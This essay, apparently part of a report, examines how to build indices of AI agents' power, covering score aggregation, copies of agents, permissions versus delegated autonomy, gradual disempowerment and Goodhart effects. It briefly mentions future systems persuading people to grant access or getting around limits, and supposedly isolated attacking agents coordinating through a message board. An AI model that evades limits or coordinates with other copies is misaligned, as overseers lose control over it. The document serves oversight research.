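Any weighted average can hide an extreme. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, whatever the weights, one system can have a higher average than another and still be worse on the dimension that matters most. Averaging indicators of power creates a similar problem. An agent that scores 10, 0 and 0 on three indicators averages 3.3, while one that scores 4 on all three averages 4. If the 10 means that the first agent can assign itself any role in the firm's cloud account, ranking it second is hard to defend. The paper concludes that a score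 may rank systems that have already met separate requirements, but can't show that a system meets those requirements.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, makes this worse. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) measures capability this way, so a zero on any dimension makes the index zero. That may suit a test of all-round ability, but it would give a power score of zero to the agent that can assign itself any role. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) note that power means, a wider family of averages, also let high scores make up for low ones. *AURA* (2025), a risk score for agents, keeps a weighted sum but adds a measure of how far one or two items dominate it, which would at least flag the lopsided agent.

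The auditors could instead publish all the scores side by side as a *profile*. This keeps the difference between A and B visible but doesn't put them in order. They could also rank one deployment above another only when it leads on every indicator. A deployment with scores of 10, 9 and 7 would then rank above both A and B, which would stay unranked against each other. With three unrelated indicators, one deployment leads on all of them in a quarter of pairs. With six, this happens in only one pair in 32. Real indicators probably rise together to some extent, so more pairs could be ranked, but many would remain unranked.

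Thresholds on single indicators avoid the need for exchange rates between indicators. If a score of 8 on any indicator triggers an inspection, A is inspected because of its permissions and B because of its money. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) use this kind of rule in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. They score agents as low, medium or high on twelve dimensions, including action authority, reversibility and control over other agents, and put any agent with at least one "high" in the top tier. They also calculate an average, which they say separates the low tier from the medium one. But under their stated rules, a single "medium" already rules out the low tier, so the average doesn't affect an agent's tier.

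Such a rule can put nearly every agent in the top tier. If each agent had a 10% chance of scoring high on each of twelve independent dimensions, 72% of agents would end up there. The thresholds need to be few and high to be much use to the regulator with 20 inspectors.

### How indicators interact

Adding scores also assumes that the effect of each score doesn't depend on the others. Suppose one agent has every permission in the firm, but a careful person reviews each action before it goes ahead. Another has half the permissions, and half of its actions go ahead without review. On scales from 0 to 1, the first agent scores 1 for permissions and 0 for freedom to act, and the second scores 0.5 for both. Each agent's scores add up to 1, but their products are 0 and 0.25. The product is the better guide here, because review limits what an agent can do with any of its permissions.

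Other pairs of indicators combine differently:

| Relationship | Example | Sensible way to combine them |
|---|---|---|
| Separate capacities | Two budgets that an agent can spend independently | Add |
| One scales the other | The size of possible payments and the share that go ahead without review | Multiply |
| Both are necessary | A spending limit and the balance behind it | Take the smaller |
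| Either is enough | Two passwords for the same database | Take the larger |

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for banks' agents that combines some of these rules:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Here I is the greatest harm an error could cause, from 1 to 10, and A is autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is a weighted count of tools, capped at 20, with weights from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer.

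Narayanan and Nagaraj use a maximum in their formula to avoid overrating agents like their document indexer, which has 60 read-only tools and can do little harm. Simply adding the tool weights to the product of impact and autonomy would give it a score of 32, which they say would wrongly rank it near the top tier. Ranked by that sum, it would come eighth of their 17 agents, so the problem is real but smaller than they suggest. With their formula, it scores 9.2 and comes eleventh.

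The maximum of 20 creates another problem, because an agent with four wire-transfer tools also reaches it and so gets the same tool score as the indexer. Adding harmless tools can still move an agent into a higher tier. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 2 scores 9.2 with four read-only tools, which puts it in the bottom tier, and 16.4 with 40, which puts it in the middle tier.

Multiplying by autonomy is sound in principle, but the multiplier should be based on evidence. This formula cuts the product of impact and autonomy by 80% when a person must approve every action. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would justify a cut of about 14%.

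A good reading on one indicator may also not offset a bad reading on another. Anthropic describes an agent's behaviour as the result of four layers working together, and warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through one overly permissive tool.

### Counting copies of an agent

Auditors have to decide what counts as a deployment before they can score one. Suppose a firm runs a thousand copies of a purchasing agent, each with its own log and $500 to spend. Each log shows only $500, but together the copies control $500,000. If, however, they all draw on one account that holds $20,000, their combined total is only $20,000.

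Whether to count copies together depends on what could make them act together:

| What the copies share | What could move them all at once | When to count them together |
|---|---|---|
| A principal | One firm's decision | When measuring how much power the firm has through its agents |
| Instructions | A message or event that every copy responds to in the same way | When estimating the largest loss on a bad day |
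| Only the model | A flaw in the model, or an update from its provider | When asking about the model or the provider, but not about any one deployer |

Shared instructions matter because they make mistakes coincide. Suppose each of the thousand agents has a 1% chance of wasting its $500 on any given day. The firm loses an average of $5,000 a day whether or not the mistakes are independent. If they are independent, it loses more than $10,000 on fewer than two days in a thousand. But if the same misleading message fools every copy at once, the firm loses $500,000 on one day in a hundred.

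If a thousand firms each run one copy of an AI system, they normally count as a thousand small holders of power, since each firm gives its own instructions and can switch off only its own agent. But copies that are meant to be separate may still communicate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to be isolated but coordinated through a message board. A channel between copies is therefore another reason to count them together.

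Scores for groups of agents often miss what the agents can do together. Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the highest tier among its members, so a system of a thousand low-tier agents is still rated low-tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that agents that pass their tests individually can still produce unintended results when they work together.

Copies can also distort measures of time. Anthropic notes that helper agents shorten turns by working in parallel. If ten helpers finish in 4 minutes what one agent did in 40, turn length falls by 90%, even though people have delegated the same amount of work.

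### Permissions, practice or dependence

Researchers also disagree about what a measure of power should cover. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, for example, recommends assessing three things to reduce the chance that people become unable to direct or stop an AI system. *Deployment context* is the task and its setting, so a system that transcribes old military archives differs from one that helps select targets. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities available to a system, such as a connection to a social media site. *Permissions* determine what it may do with them, such as read posts but not publish any. Stix and colleagues judge affordances and permissions together because a system needs both to act.

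Stix and colleagues' best argument is that a deployer can already list what its agent can reach and is allowed to do, and can take some of it away. By contrast, researchers haven't agreed on which abilities would let a model escape control, what smaller abilities those consist of, or what level would be dangerous. The playbook gives no risk estimate or formula, so it wouldn't settle which of two systems has more power. Stix and colleagues also expect restrictions to be hard to maintain. They make agents less useful, which gives deployers a reason to loosen them, and future systems may persuade people to grant more access or find ways around the limits. If some systems do find ways around them, a list of permissions would be least reliable for the systems that matter most.

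A list of permissions also stays the same when a manager who used to read every purchase request stops reading them. This is why Anthropic argues that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model may stop to ask a question, the user may let it run, and the product sets the defaults. The strongest evidence is that new and experienced users of the same product give it different amounts of freedom. A score therefore describes one deployment at one time, and auditors have to keep repeating the measurement.

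Anthropic also uses this argument to oppose rules that would require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so this position serves its interests, but the testers' low refusal rate supports the position. Anthropic's autonomy scores would be hard to include in an index because the company considers them more meaningful for comparing actions than as absolute values.

These two positions fit together fairly well. Apollo's approach covers what an agent could do, and Anthropic's covers how much of that people delegate to it. For a single deployment, something like the product of the two seems a reasonable measure of power to aim for.

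In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a possible loss of human power that neither approach would detect. They argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, for example, tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they depend on them less. If AI takes over most work, institutions everywhere could lose their incentive to serve people, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

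Suppose a state gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, so a general strike would threaten most of its income. If AI does most of the work 20 years later and wage taxes supply only 10%, the same strike would threaten much less. Citizens would have lost most of their leverage, even though every agent stayed within its permissions and no log recorded the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar outcome in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that no single agent or defining event causes this kind of loss. Even a perfect total of the indicators for all the world's agents would therefore fail to measure it.

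Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual use of AI might affect the wider economy. If people working with AI systems produce cheaper work that reflects human values less well than work people do alone, competition could spread that work.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of unsupervised AI spending. Approval and payment records could supply some of the data for the last two. But Kulveit and colleagues accept that few external reference points exist for interpreting such figures. If AI made 30% of corporate decisions, people might have lost influence or only saved time.

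The theory of gradual disempowerment is still loosely defined. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines the term. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. That criticism weakens the forecast more than it weakens the point about measurement, because institutions can come to depend less on people even if progress is slow. Statistics on taxes, wages and employment would probably show such a change sooner than agents' logs would.

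### What an indicator should predict

The OECD handbook recommends checking proxy measures against direct measurements where data permit. In one of its examples, a statistician who can't find out how many employees use computers might count how many have access to one. Permissions pose a very similar problem, because they show access rather than use. The handbook also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. Permissions and budgets are closer to inputs, while the decisions a system changes are outputs, so an index that adds them together may count the same power twice.

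A score that measures power should predict the effects of power. Agents with higher scores should tend to do more damage when they go wrong. An outage of a high-scoring system should disrupt more work, and withholding its advice should change more decisions. The score should also fall sharply when an administrator removes the agent's most powerful permission. The unused share of permissions fails this last test, because removing the right to assign roles barely changed it in the earlier example.

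The checks that Stein and Anthropic made on their models' labels are weaker than this, because they show whether the labels are accurate but not whether an agent that scores 8 has more effect on the world than one that scores 4. Narayanan and Nagaraj tried their score on 17 simulated agents, and Liu and colleagues used an illustrative example.

Testing predictions of damage requires a lot of data, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose 0.1% of low-scoring agents and 0.3% of high-scoring ones cause a serious incident each year. A firm with 500 of each would expect about two incidents in total, too few to show whether the groups differ. With 10,000 of each, researchers would expect 10 incidents among the low-scoring agents and 30 among the high-scoring ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Few firms have that many agents, so they would need to pool their records. Planned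 outages and experiments that withhold advice need fewer agents, and a single firm could run them.

### Once deployers are judged by the score

Even an indicator that passes these tests can fail later. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. Suppose regulators start inspecting agents with many tools or with more than $1,000 to spend. A firm could replace 40 narrow tools with one command shell, or divide an agent's $5,000 among ten agents with $500 each. If the regulators then require approvals, the firm could send the requests to a clerk who approves 800 a day. None of these changes reduces what the agents can do, and replacing the tools with a shell probably increases it.

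Kulveit and colleagues expect this sort of evasion, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more a company gains by getting around it.

If 300 agents have limits between $950 and $1,000 and only five have limits just above $1,000, firms are probably setting them to avoid inspection. People also like round numbers, so auditors would get better evidence by comparing these limits with those set before the inspection rule. The index's designers can cheat as well, for example by moving the ends of a scale. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* proposes to guard against this by keeping the ends fixed for a set period and publishing the raw figures beside the scaled ones.

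The most durable indicators are those that a firm can't easily lower without giving up some power. Splitting a system into ten agents doesn't lower measured spending if the card issuer's records are totaled by principal, and switching to a shell doesn't lower the score if the indicator counts reachable outcomes instead of tools. Human review is easier to fake, because a firm can put a person's name on any decision. If regulators counted only the decisions that a system makes without review, the housing office's system would already score zero, although its advice changes 9,000 decisions a year.
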